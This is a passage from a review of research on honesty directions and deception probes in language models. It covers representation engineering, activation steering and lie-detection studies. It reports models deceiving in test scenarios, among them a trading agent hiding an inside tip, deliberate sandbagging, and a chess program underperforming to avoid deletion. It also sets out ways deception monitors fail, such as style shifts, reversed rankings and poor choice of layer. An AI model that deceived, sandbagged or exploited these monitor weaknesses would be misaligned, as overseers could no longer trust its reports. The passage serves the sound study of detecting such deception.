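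These directions came from other TruthfulQA questions, so the main result is in-distribution. Li and colleagues also applied them unchanged to three other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. These gains show modest transfer between sets of factual questions, none of which gave the model a reason to lie.

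### Three directions in one paper

*Representation Engineering*, from October 2023, brought such techniques together under one name. Zou and colleagues divided them into reading and control, and the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) still describes the field this way. Their work on honesty is easy to misread as a series of tests of one vector. In fact it uses three kinds of direction, computed from different prompts:

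| What the prompts contrast | What the direction was tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of varying truthfulness, which the model is asked to judge | Picking the true answer in TruthfulQA | 50% to 70% accuracy |
| Pretending to be an honest or a dishonest person | Held-out statements, scans of two stories, a lie detector, steering a statement of fact | Over 90% accuracy on the held-out statements; examples only for the rest |
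| Requests to give a truthful or an untruthful answer | Steering on TruthfulQA | Gains of 3.1 and 6.5 points |

A success in one row is therefore only indirect evidence about the directions in the others.

The direction in the first row is a truth direction. Zou and colleagues ask the model how truthful each candidate answer to a question is, and pick the one whose activation scores highest. For the three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, Meta's chat model, this method was much more accurate than the standard MC1 procedure:

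| Model | Standard MC1 | Asking the model to rate each answer in words | Reading the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 to 58.9 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 to 54.2 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 to 69.8 |

The ranges in the last column cover three sources of examples, some of which supplied as few as ten. The results are similar across the sources, which is good evidence that the direction does not depend on one dataset. Zou and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the models often knowingly give answers they represent as false, which would make them dishonest.

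The middle column makes this doubtful, because asking the 13B model to rate the answers recovers nearly all of the same information. If the truth can be obtained by asking, the model isn't hiding it. The standard procedure may produce low scores because the model assigns high probability to popular misconceptions as text, whether or not it would assert them.

Zou and colleagues also tested what happens when the user suggests a randomly chosen rating before asking for the model's own. For the 7B model, the effect on the direction's accuracy depended heavily on which token's activations they read. With the last token, their default, accuracy fell from 53.9% to 37.9%. With the token "truth" in the prompt, it fell only from 52.0% to 49.2%. The accuracy of the ratings the model gave in words fell from 32.2% to 27.3%, a smaller drop than with the last token.

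### Scans of a model with a reason to lie

"The honesty vector" usually refers to the direction in the second row. It was over 90% accurate at distinguishing held-out examples with an honest instruction from those with a dishonest one. The held-out examples use the same two instructions as the training examples, so the result is in-distribution.

Zou and colleagues then looked for transfer to cases with no such instruction. They gave Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chat model, two short scenarios and scored the first 40 tokens of each reply at every layer. In one scenario, the model has copied a friend's homework, and when the user asks what it would tell the teacher, it replies that it would confess. In the other, it has killed a person and doesn't want to get caught, and when the user asks what it would tell the police, it replies that it would claim self-defence. The second reply shows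 much more activity in the dishonest direction.

This was the first sign that a direction derived from instructed statements might respond to a lie with a motive. The evidence is weak because it comes from only one text of each kind, and the two differ in subject and seriousness as well as honesty. A direction that responded to violence or guilt would produce the same contrast.

The model also may not have lied. The user asked what it would say to the police, and its answer may have been sincere. The scenario does not rule out self-defence either. At most, the model described a lie that a character might tell.

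### A lie detector that reacts to talk of lying

Zou and colleagues turn the direction into a detector by reversing the sign of the honesty score and summing it over the 20 middle layers, where reading worked best. This gives each token of a reply a dishonesty score.

In the main example, the model plays a student with a D− who has thrown out the teacher's gradebook. The teacher asks the students to report their own grades. The model first says it would admit to the D−. When the user asks what it would do if it had to avoid a bad grade, it says it would claim a B+ and adds that this is a lie. The dishonesty score is higher for the second reply, as it should be if the detector works.

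The detector also flagged "say that I did better" in the first reply, where the model says that lying may be tempting but that it is important to be honest. In the second reply, it flagged a remark about which grade would raise suspicion. Zou and colleagues take this to mean that the detector picks up activity associated with the act of lying as well as lies themselves. For a user, flagging that activity when the model is not lying is a false alarm.

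They found the same problem with a detector for immorality, which reacted to "use the gun" in a reply where the model said it would not use the gun. They compare this to the honesty example, suggest that it happened because the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour, and acknowledge that such an indicator may not reliably track intent.

When the model named the D− grade, it gave D a probability of 39.8%, C 37.3%, B 11.6% and A 11.3%. They read this as a potential for dishonesty that the final answer doesn't show. That is possible, but a model that was just unsure how the story should continue would also spread its probability over several letters.

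Zou and colleagues report that the detector also responds to hallucinations, which are false claims that a model makes up, and they count this in its favour. But a hallucination may be a sincere error, and a detector that responds to sincere errors may be tracking falsehood or uncertainty rather than dishonesty.

Zou and colleagues don't report how often the detector misses lies or how often it flags honest replies, which anyone using it would need to know. They leave a comprehensive evaluation to future research, and the later detection studies provide one.

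### Steering towards honesty and away from it

Zou and colleagues next add the same direction, the honesty vector, to the model's activations or subtract it from them. When asked for a fact about the world, the model answers that the highest mountain is Mount Everest. When they subtract the vector, it states a falsehood. When they prompt the model to lie, it does so, but adding the vector makes it give the true answer, naming Everest and the Himalayas. They report that this worked in all cases but don't say how many they tried.

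The experiment shows that the direction affects what the model says. It involves very little transfer, though, because the vector came from a model pretending to be an honest or dishonest person "making statements about the world", and the model makes the same kind of statement in the test.

The direction may encode whether the model has been told to lie, rather than honesty. Subtracting the vector would then have the same effect as giving that instruction, and adding it would cancel the instruction. This would explain both results, and it would mean the vector might do nothing for a model that lies without being told to.

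The test on TruthfulQA is more demanding, and it has numbers. Here Zou and colleagues compute the fixed vector from a general collection of instructions called Alpaca, once with a request for a truthful answer and once with a request for an untruthful one. None of the benchmark's questions go into the vector. They compare it with activation addition from a single pair of prompts, with contrast vectors recomputed for each input, and with the low-rank adapters they train to imitate contrast vectors. The table gives MC1 accuracy in per cent:

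| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation addition, one pair | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Low-rank adapters | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector for each input | 47.9 | 54.0 |

The paper's headline result, an improvement of 18.1 percentage points, came from the contrast vector on the 13B model. The fixed vector gained 6.5 points on that model and 3.1 on the 7B model, or roughly 53 and 25 more correct answers out of 817 questions. Its gain on the 7B model was less than a fifth of the contrast vector's and barely larger than that of a vector made from one pair of prompts.

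Only the fixed vector tests whether one direction transfers to new questions. A contrast vector is computed from the test question itself, so it can carry information about that question, such as which answer the model finds more truthful. Its success on many questions shows that the two instructions affect the model differently, but that difference may vary from question to question.

Zou and colleagues also mention that telling the model to be more truthful did not raise its MC1 accuracy, whereas steering did. It is harder to say whether steering made the model more honest. They present the gain as a reduction in dishonesty, which depends on their earlier conclusion that the models knew the right answers and misreported them.

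### Four kinds of evidence

Zou and colleagues set a higher standard than their honesty experiments meet. They distinguish four kinds of experiment, borrowing the last two from neuroscience and genetics:

| Experiment | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predicts the concept from the activations | The direction accompanies the concept |
| Manipulation | Strengthens or weakens the direction and watches the behaviour | The direction has a causal effect |
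| Termination | Removes the direction and measures the loss in performance | The model needs the direction |
| Recovery | Removes the concept entirely, then puts back only the direction | The direction is sufficient |

They demonstrate the first three on utility, meaning how pleasant a situation is. They use LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and pairs of scenarios, one better for the person in it than the other. They compute five directions: the difference between the words "Love" and "Hate", a principal component, the line between two clusters found without labels, the difference of means, and the weights of a logistic regression.

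The correlation test measures how well each direction classifies new scenarios. In the manipulation test, the model continues 250 scenarios that have been cut off in the middle, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. A separate model then judges whether the continuation with the vector added is more positive. The termination test projects the direction out of the activations and measures how far accuracy falls.

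Logistic regression classified best, but adding or subtracting its direction barely changed what the model wrote. The difference between "Love" and "Hate" did well at both classification and steering, but removing it caused no noticeable loss. The difference of means performed best overall, and the two unsupervised methods also had clear effects in all three experiments.

Li and colleagues had found something similar for truth. Steering LLaMA-7B along the weights of their probes raised its score on written answers from 30.5% to 34.8%, while steering along the difference of means raised it to 42.3%. A random direction gave 31.2%. Two groups working on different concepts thus found that a direction that classifies well does not necessarily steer well, so a high detection score is weak evidence that an honesty vector will change behaviour.

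For honesty, Zou and colleagues report only correlation and manipulation experiments. A termination experiment would remove the honesty direction and check whether the model can still lie when told to. If it could, the direction would not be essential to lying, no matter how well it separated instructions to be honest from instructions to lie.

### Contrastive activation addition

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (December 2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues applied the subtraction used in activation addition to hundreds of contrast pairs. The two texts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in one token, the answer letter (A or B). The steering vector is the difference between the two sets' mean activations at that letter. Later work often cites the paper under Panickssery's earlier surname, Rimsky.

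Panickssery and colleagues steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, which are related to honesty, but they did not steer honesty itself. On Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the hallucination vector raised the average probability of the hallucinated answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. Subtracting it also made the model less accurate on MMLU, where the probability of correct answers fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

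The sycophancy vector had less consistent effects. On held-out multiple-choice questions, subtracting it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60. On open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated the 7B model's replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 10. Adding the vector raised the average rating from 0.58 to 1.26, and subtracting it lowered the average to 0.26. The vector was derived from multiple-choice questions, so its effect transferred to a new format, though the changes were small on a ten-point scale.

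Panickssery and colleagues also tried the sycophancy vector on TruthfulQA. They reasoned that a sycophantic model says what sounds good to the user instead of what it takes to be true, so reducing sycophancy should mean fewer popular misconceptions. Subtracting the vector raised the average probability of the correct answer by 0.02 in the 13B model and 0.01 in the 7B model, while adding it lowered the probability by 0.03 and 0.05 respectively. These changes are in the predicted direction, but they call the effect small and say the relationship needs more investigation.

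## Detection experiments: does a direction learned from one kind of lie find another?

Zou and colleagues demonstrated their lie detector on a few conversations and left a full evaluation to later research. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, carried one out in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They fitted probes to short, simple examples and tested them on longer exchanges in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct deceives somebody for a reason. The probes ranked nearly every deceptive reply above nearly every honest one. Researchers who have since changed the model, the kind of lie or the style of the text have often found much weaker detection, and sometimes that honest replies rank above deceptive ones.

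### Near-perfect detection in a 70-billion-parameter model

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used two main training sets. The first, almost the same as that of Zou and colleagues, consists of true facts that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The second consists of short role-play scenarios that give a character a concrete reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. According to von Klinski and colleagues, they replaced principal component analysis for the instructed pairs with a logistic regression probe on the activations of individual tokens. They scored each new reply by averaging the probe's scores over the reply's tokens.

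They tested the probes on three kinds of deception:

- In the insider trading test, the model acts as a trading agent that has used an inside tip and conceals this from its manager.
- In the sandbagging test, the model deliberately performs below its ability on multiple-choice questions.
- In the role-play test, the model plays characters who have a reason to lie.

The probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. It caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of replies in ordinary chat unrelated to deception. The instructed pairs contain no lies and no motives, so this result is much stronger evidence of transfer than the two stories that Zou and colleagues scanned.

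Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nevertheless call the performance insufficient as a robust defence against deception. They found that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the share of lies caught. The training data are little help in choosing a layer. When von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt the instructed-pairs probe, the usual rule of taking the earliest layer with the best score on held-out training data gave layer 4 of 80. They chose layer 22 instead because it worked best on a set of deceptive role-plays, and the original researchers had chosen their layer the same way. This method requires realistic examples of deception.

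The threshold also seems to have been miscalculated. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) could reproduce the published catch rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The threshold should be the score that 1% of ordinary replies exceed, after averaging over each reply's tokens. The code instead used the score that 1% of individual tokens exceed, which gives long replies more weight. With the correct threshold, the catch rate on role-play fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction must therefore have raised the threshold, so the original one flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. The error does not affect the AUROC values of 0.96 to 0.999, because AUROC uses no threshold.

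*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found that probes trained on one kind of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could also detect another. Each scenario contained a fact and a question about it. Some scenarios instructed the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC of 0.918 on uninstructed deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on uninstructed deception. Transfer in the other direction was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999.

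Luikham suggests two reasons for the asymmetry. Uninstructed deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them can also find more obvious ones. Alternatively, the labels for uninstructed replies were noisier because a language model judged whether each reply was deceptive, and this noise may have kept the probe from relying on peculiarities of the setting. A probe trained on instructed replies also did poorly at telling omissions from fabrications in uninstructed ones. It recognised only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions, though it recognised over 99% of honest replies.

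### The same text in smaller models

In August 2026 another researcher ran Apollo's dialogues through five smaller open models: Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion. The researcher first recomputed the nine published AUROC values from Apollo's released scores and matched them exactly. The researcher then trained three probes on each small model, one each for the role-play, insider trading and sandbagging datasets, and tested each probe on the other two datasets, which gave 30 cross-dataset results.

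| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the probe's own dataset (mean for each model) | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| The other two datasets (mean of 30 tests) | 0.468 |
| Role-play probe on sandbagging (five models) | 0.157 to 0.273 |

The mean of 0.468 combines two kinds of failure. In the five tests from role-play to sandbagging, the probes consistently rated honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The other 25 tests average about 0.52, so the probes did little better than chance on them. Reversing the sign would raise the five sandbagging values to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a user would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that the sign was wrong.

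These results are compatible with the ones from the 70B model because the two tests differ in several ways. The small models only processed text in which the 70B model had lied, so their activations show how they represent another model's deception. A model with 1 billion parameters may lack the information to answer a difficult question, in which case it cannot represent the chosen answer as deliberately wrong. The small-model probes also learned from the three test datasets, whereas Apollo's main probe learned from instructed pairs. Finally, the small-model probes averaged over the whole reply, including reasoning that Apollo had left out of its scores.

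### How a ranking can reverse

A probe can score deceptive replies below honest ones even if its direction includes a real signal of deception. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for deception and the second for some other property of the text, and the probe's direction is (1, 2). In the role-play data, deceptive replies differ from honest ones by (1, 1), which raises their score by 1 + 2 = 3. In the sandbagging data, they differ by (1, −1) because they are higher in deception but lower in the other property, so their score changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and they rank below the honest replies.

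In the sandbagging data, the other property may well be the subject of the question. Most of the deceptive answers are to questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and most of the honest ones are to questions from MMLU. Of the 912 examples, only 21 are deceptive answers to MMLU questions and 29 are honest answers to WMDP questions. A detector that used only the test each question came from would reach an AUROC of 0.946. This may be why probes trained on sandbagging data scored 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging data in every small model, even the one with 1 billion parameters. The imbalance also makes the 70B result on sandbagging harder to interpret, because a probe that responded to hazardous subjects would score well there too.

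Format is another candidate, since the role-plays are free dialogue and the sandbagging answers follow a fixed multiple-choice layout. The same researcher tested this on the 3B Llama model by replacing each sandbagging reply with a single sentence that gave only the selected answer. The effect depended on which tokens the probe used, both in training and in testing:

| Tokens averaged | Original reply | One-sentence reply |
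|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

Averaging only the last four tokens of the original replies removed the reversal. Shortening the replies to one sentence brought the probe that averaged all tokens about three quarters of the way back to chance, but made the probe that averaged only the last four worse. In earlier trials, removing only the formatting tags did not noticeably help. So the format of the reply matters, but no single feature accounts for the reversal. The one-sentence replies also lack the reasoning that showed the model was sandbagging.

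The layer seems to matter as well. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on the same role-play dataset in the same 8B Llama model, and also averaged over the whole reply. They used layer 15 of 32, which earlier work had found best for transfer, whereas the August test used a layer about a quarter of the way up. Their probe scored 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the August test. It also scored 0.706 on the agent's report to its manager about the insider trade and 0.874 on a second insider trading dataset. These scores are still well below those for the 70B model, but the reversal on sandbagging evidently doesn't always occur in the 8B model.

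Yoo and Skapars then tested whether the 8B model lacked the necessary information or the probe had failed to use it. They kept only the 100 principal components along which the role-play activations vary most. Probes trained directly on each target dataset within this smaller space reached AUROCs of 0.869 to 0.950, so the information was present and the role-play probe had found the wrong direction.

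Next, they searched for a small set of components that would let a probe trained only on role-play work on other datasets. In the worked example, this means dropping the second number, so that deceptive replies score higher in both datasets. Using only 8 to 15 components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on the insider trade report and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. However, they chose the components using labelled examples from the target dataset, so the result shows only what a better choice could achieve.

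To choose components without such labels, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well it was likely to generalise. With the 19 best-rated components, the probe reached 0.881 on the insider trading report but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily gave no improvement over using all of them, which suggests that the original probe relied mainly on features specific to role-play.

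### Harder tests on large models

The problem also occurs in larger models. Von Klinski and colleagues tested both of Apollo's main probes on lies that Llama 3.3 70B told in character. They gave the model 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and asked each about 100 yes-or-no questions that the persona would get wrong. They also recorded the model's ordinary answers to the same questions. The instructed-pairs probe separated the ordinary answers from the personas' answers with an AUROC of 0.862, and the role-play probe with an AUROC of 0.941.

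In that comparison, however, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows an ordinary one, so a probe can tell them apart by the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the persona prompt. The instructed-pairs probe fell to 0.438, slightly below chance, while the role-play probe fell only to 0.819. Two probes from the same research group, on the same model, differed greatly in how well they transferred. The role-play probe had also scored higher when the prompts differed, so a user relying on that test would have picked the better probe but expected far too much of either.

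*Liars' Bench* (2025) is a broader test, for which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues collected lies from four open models. Some of the models lied in response to a prompt, and others after training that gave them something to conceal. According to Cooney and colleagues, both Apollo's kind of probe and a detector based on unrelated follow-up questions had a balanced accuracy close to chance in many of the settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest replies that it lets through.

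Label errors account for some of this. One setting in *Liars' Bench* counts a reply as a lie if the model answers a WMDP question correctly under several harmless phrasings but wrongly when the question seems to serve a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues used another language model to check Llama's replies in this setting. The checking model rejected the supposedly correct answer for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If all these labels were wrong, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only about 0.77. The checking model makes mistakes too, but manual spot checks of WMDP found errors at a similarly high rate.

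Other labels are debatable because the definition of lying in *Liars' Bench* does not require an intention to mislead. The research organisation EleutherAI (2026) cites a reply in which the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The benchmark labels this reply as deceptive, even though it would not deceive anyone who read all of it.

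EleutherAI also had trouble with transfer in a July 2026 competition where 19 teams built lie detectors for models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. One of the organisers' probes reached an AUROC of 0.950 for a Qwen model on one dataset and 0.464 for a Gemma model on another. EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes of its own, mostly from differences of means, and later tested the five it still had on a wide range of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets and was significantly reversed on at least one, so reversals also occur in models with more than 9 billion parameters.

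EleutherAI's final entry relied mainly on a separate 9-billion-parameter model that read the conversation and checked the facts. This approach reached a mean AUROC of 0.926 without access to the suspect model's internals. Adding internal signals raised it to 0.945, but the entry mostly obtained those signals by asking the suspect model to judge its own conversation and reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no". EleutherAI used a linear probe only when the conversation involved tools and contained no claims that the reading model could check.

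### Fine-tuning a model as a lie detector

A linear probe might fail to transfer because it is too simple to represent deception in general. If so, a more flexible detector should do better. To test one, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer whether the assistant in it had lied.

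They collected lies by asking a model a question in a neutral setting, asking again under pressure, and looking for a contradiction. Their 12 settings included a public relations officer asked about a product recall, a chess program that faces deletion if it plays too well, and a user who states a wrong opinion. Training on lies that the models themselves had told removed one possible cause of earlier failures, which was that researchers had trained detectors on lies the model would not have told.

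Hopkins and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on half the types of lie and tested them on the other half. On the types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely above what the models achieved when asked whether they had lied. Further training did not close the gap, and combining more types of lie in the training data did not help. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples.

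Transfer depended on how similar two settings looked. A detector trained on models that denied they could make pictures from text characters also worked on the chess program, which pretended to be less able than it was. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lie could barely detect sandbagging. These results resemble those for linear probes on small models, though the detectors here could use anything the model could compute.

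Linear methods are therefore not the only cause of the failure to transfer. If a linear detector can reach high accuracy by learning what a sycophantic answer or a denial of ability looks like, a more flexible detector can learn the same shortcut. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, detected the lies from the text alone with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, using suitable prompts and no fine-tuning.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three other explanations, which concern the lies more than the detectors. First, the model may have no access to the reason for its answer. In one setting, worked examples taught it to choose whichever answer had a star, and it later justified that answer with other arguments. If the part of the model that writes the justification has no information about the star's influence, training cannot teach the model to report it. Second, some replies may be reflexes, such as giving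 in to a user without planning to mislead. Third, a role may change what the model believes, so the public relations officer's statement is sincere within the role.

The last two explanations would make some of the labels wrong. A review by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels overall, and 46% in a setting that tested whether models judge a statement differently when they think it is their own. But wrong labels alone can't explain why the detectors did so well on the types of lie they were trained on. They had learned something consistent about each setting, even if it was not dishonesty.

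### What separates the successes from the failures

Lies seem easier to detect in more capable models. Cooney and colleagues trained Apollo's kind of probe separately for open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They tested the probes on trivia answers given under 64 prompts that induced lying, for reasons ranging from direct instruction to pressure, and 64 that induced honesty. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 and tended to rise with a model's score on a general index of capability. Parameter count predicted accuracy less well. The probe for Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters reached 0.89, while the one for the older Qwen 3 with 32 billion reached 0.74.

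Prompts induced all of these lies, and the researchers tuned the probes on similar examples. Probes on more capable models were also not robust to changes in the style of the text. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four Gemma 3 models (1B to 27B parameters), using instructions to answer truthfully or falsely. On ordinary text, the probes all had an AUROC of at least 0.998. When Kumar changed the style in eight ways, including pirate speech, slang and sarcasm, the mean AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4B model and to 0.485, about chance, for the 27B model.

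Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the AUROC on the other four to 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Both models had already represented the relevant difference, so the larger model's greater weakness came from the narrow training data, not its size. However, the probes may have detected the instruction to lie rather than the lie. Kumar found that the model had answered correctly despite this instruction in 29 to 41% of the examples labelled as deceptive. A probe that separates the two classes almost perfectly must also give most of those correct answers a high deception score.

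Kumar's probes also failed to transfer between false answers to factual questions, role-play, and lies from the MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues. This failure was harder to fix, as retraining a probe at the layer that worked best for the new kind of lie did not help in either the 12B or the 27B model. Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception do not share a single direction. The failures to transfer support this conclusion better than Kumar's other evidence, that the leading principal component alone reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. That evidence is weaker because each original probe also used a single direction, yet separated the factual answers almost perfectly.

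In these studies, varied training data helped when it included the type of lie being tested. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that probes trained on one kind of true and false statement worked on only some of Apollo's datasets. Their AUROC was about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer for the user's. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked well on each of them. Kumar's probe had also seen the type of lie it was tested on, though in other styles. Hopkins and colleagues left whole types of lie out of the training data, and variety did not help them. Cooney and colleagues also tried a more varied set of instructed pairs for Apollo's probe, and the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

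*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) advises organisations to build probes for the specific threats they face instead of looking for a universal detector. This is practical when they know what kind of lie to expect, but such probes offer less protection against kinds they didn't anticipate.

The author of the training text can matter too. Researchers often train probes on text that the model did not write, because natural examples of deception are scarce. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025), Kirch and colleagues compared such text with the model's own replies for eight behaviours. The effect of the source varied between behaviours, but a change of subject or setting reduced performance more, and deception had the largest drop of the eight. Hopkins and colleagues' result fits this, since they trained their detectors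 on the models' own lies and the detectors still failed on new types of lie.

A more direct error arises when honest and deceptive examples come from different models. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that read a numerical summary of the text instead of the model's activations in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. These detectors caught 89% of sandbagging replies when the data mixed text from several models, but only 2% when honest and sandbagging replies came from the same model. They had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. This error cannot explain the reversals in the five small models, because the 70B model wrote both the honest and the deceptive replies.

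## Comparing directions: one truth direction or many?

When a probe fails on a new kind of lie, the model may have no single direction that separates honest from dishonest statements for both the new kind and the kind the probe was trained on, or it may have one that the training examples were too narrow to reveal. To find out which, researchers compute directions from several datasets and compare them. Most of this work studies truth directions, because truth is easier to label than belief. Truth directions matter for honesty because a model that lies usually says something it represents as false.

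### Negated sentences

The dispute began in 2023, when Marks and Tegmark found truth directions that carried over between unrelated topics. In LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes fitted to comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified translations of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. They also tested whether such probes merely detect probable text. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets of sentences like this, so the truth probes must have used something other than probability.

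In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reached a more negative conclusion. They trained small neural networks, rather than linear probes, on activations from the 30B LLaMA model. When trained on six other topics, the best networks classified scientific facts with an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.83, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 0.37 and 0.41, which is worse than guessing. They then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 0.53 and 0.60.

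An accuracy below one half suggests that the networks had learned something that goes with truth in ordinary sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest a candidate, which is whether the things named in the sentence are closely associated. The table gives each sentence two coordinates, one for truth and one for association:

| Sentence | True? | Are the city and country associated? | Coordinates |
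|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | (1, 1) |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No | (−1, −1) |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No | (1, −1) |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | (−1, 1) |

A difference of means computed from the first two sentences points along (1, 1). Both negated sentences score 0 along this direction, so it cannot separate them. But another direction, (1, 0), works for all four sentences.

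Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that a two-dimensional picture like this one explains the failures. One of their directions points from false to true in every sentence. The other depends on the sentence's polarity, pointing from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones, like the association coordinate in the table. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

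Bürger and colleagues then built a classifier that estimates the two directions separately. It labelled simple statements with 94% accuracy. On 52 scenarios in which the model itself had lied after some preliminary context, it reached 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression. This was good evidence that training on both affirmative and negated statements can recover a direction that ordinary training misses. However, they could not rule out that their general direction was a combination of simpler features, in which case it might fail on text where those features do not occur together.

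### Polarity gives way to truth in the middle layers

The two-dimensional result came from a single layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026) instead fitted probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

Probes trained on simple affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they almost always scored false statements above true ones. From the middle layers on, the probes also worked on negated statements. Someone who chose a layer by its score on affirmative statements could therefore pick one where the probe gets negated statements backwards.

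To explain the change, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lies along each of the two directions:

| Layer | Along the polarity-dependent direction | Along the general truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 0.38 | About 0.10 |
| 12 | About 0.33 | About 0.33 |
| 16 and later | Declining | The larger of the two |

Suppose instead that, in the Paris example, truth contributes an amount a to the activation and association an amount b. "Paris is in France" then has coordinates (a, b), and a probe trained on affirmative sentences points in that direction. The true negated sentence, at (a, −b), gets a score of a² − b². If association is stronger, this score is negative and the probe ranks true negated sentences below false ones. If the two are equally strong, the score is 0 and the probe is at chance. If truth is stronger, the probe works.

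Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, where the two are equal. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. Bürger and colleagues' finding still holds at layer 12, but at a later layer, a probe trained only on affirmative statements may handle negation without special treatment. Marks and Tegmark had already seen signs of this in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for affirmative and negated statements were opposite in early layers, at right angles further on, and aligned in later ones.

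The choice of layer does not explain every failure on negation. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed even though they used activations from the last nine of the model's 60 layers, where the newer results suggest they should succeed. Their study used an older model, a different kind of probe and the last word instead of the full stop, and any of these might explain the difference. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that linear probes on one layer learn superficial patterns of wording, and they instead analyse how activations change from layer to layer.

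### Transfer between tasks

Other researchers have compared directions from tasks that differ by much more than a one-word negation. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA alone. It was 82% accurate on that benchmark and 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. A difference-of-means probe fell from 77% to 51%.

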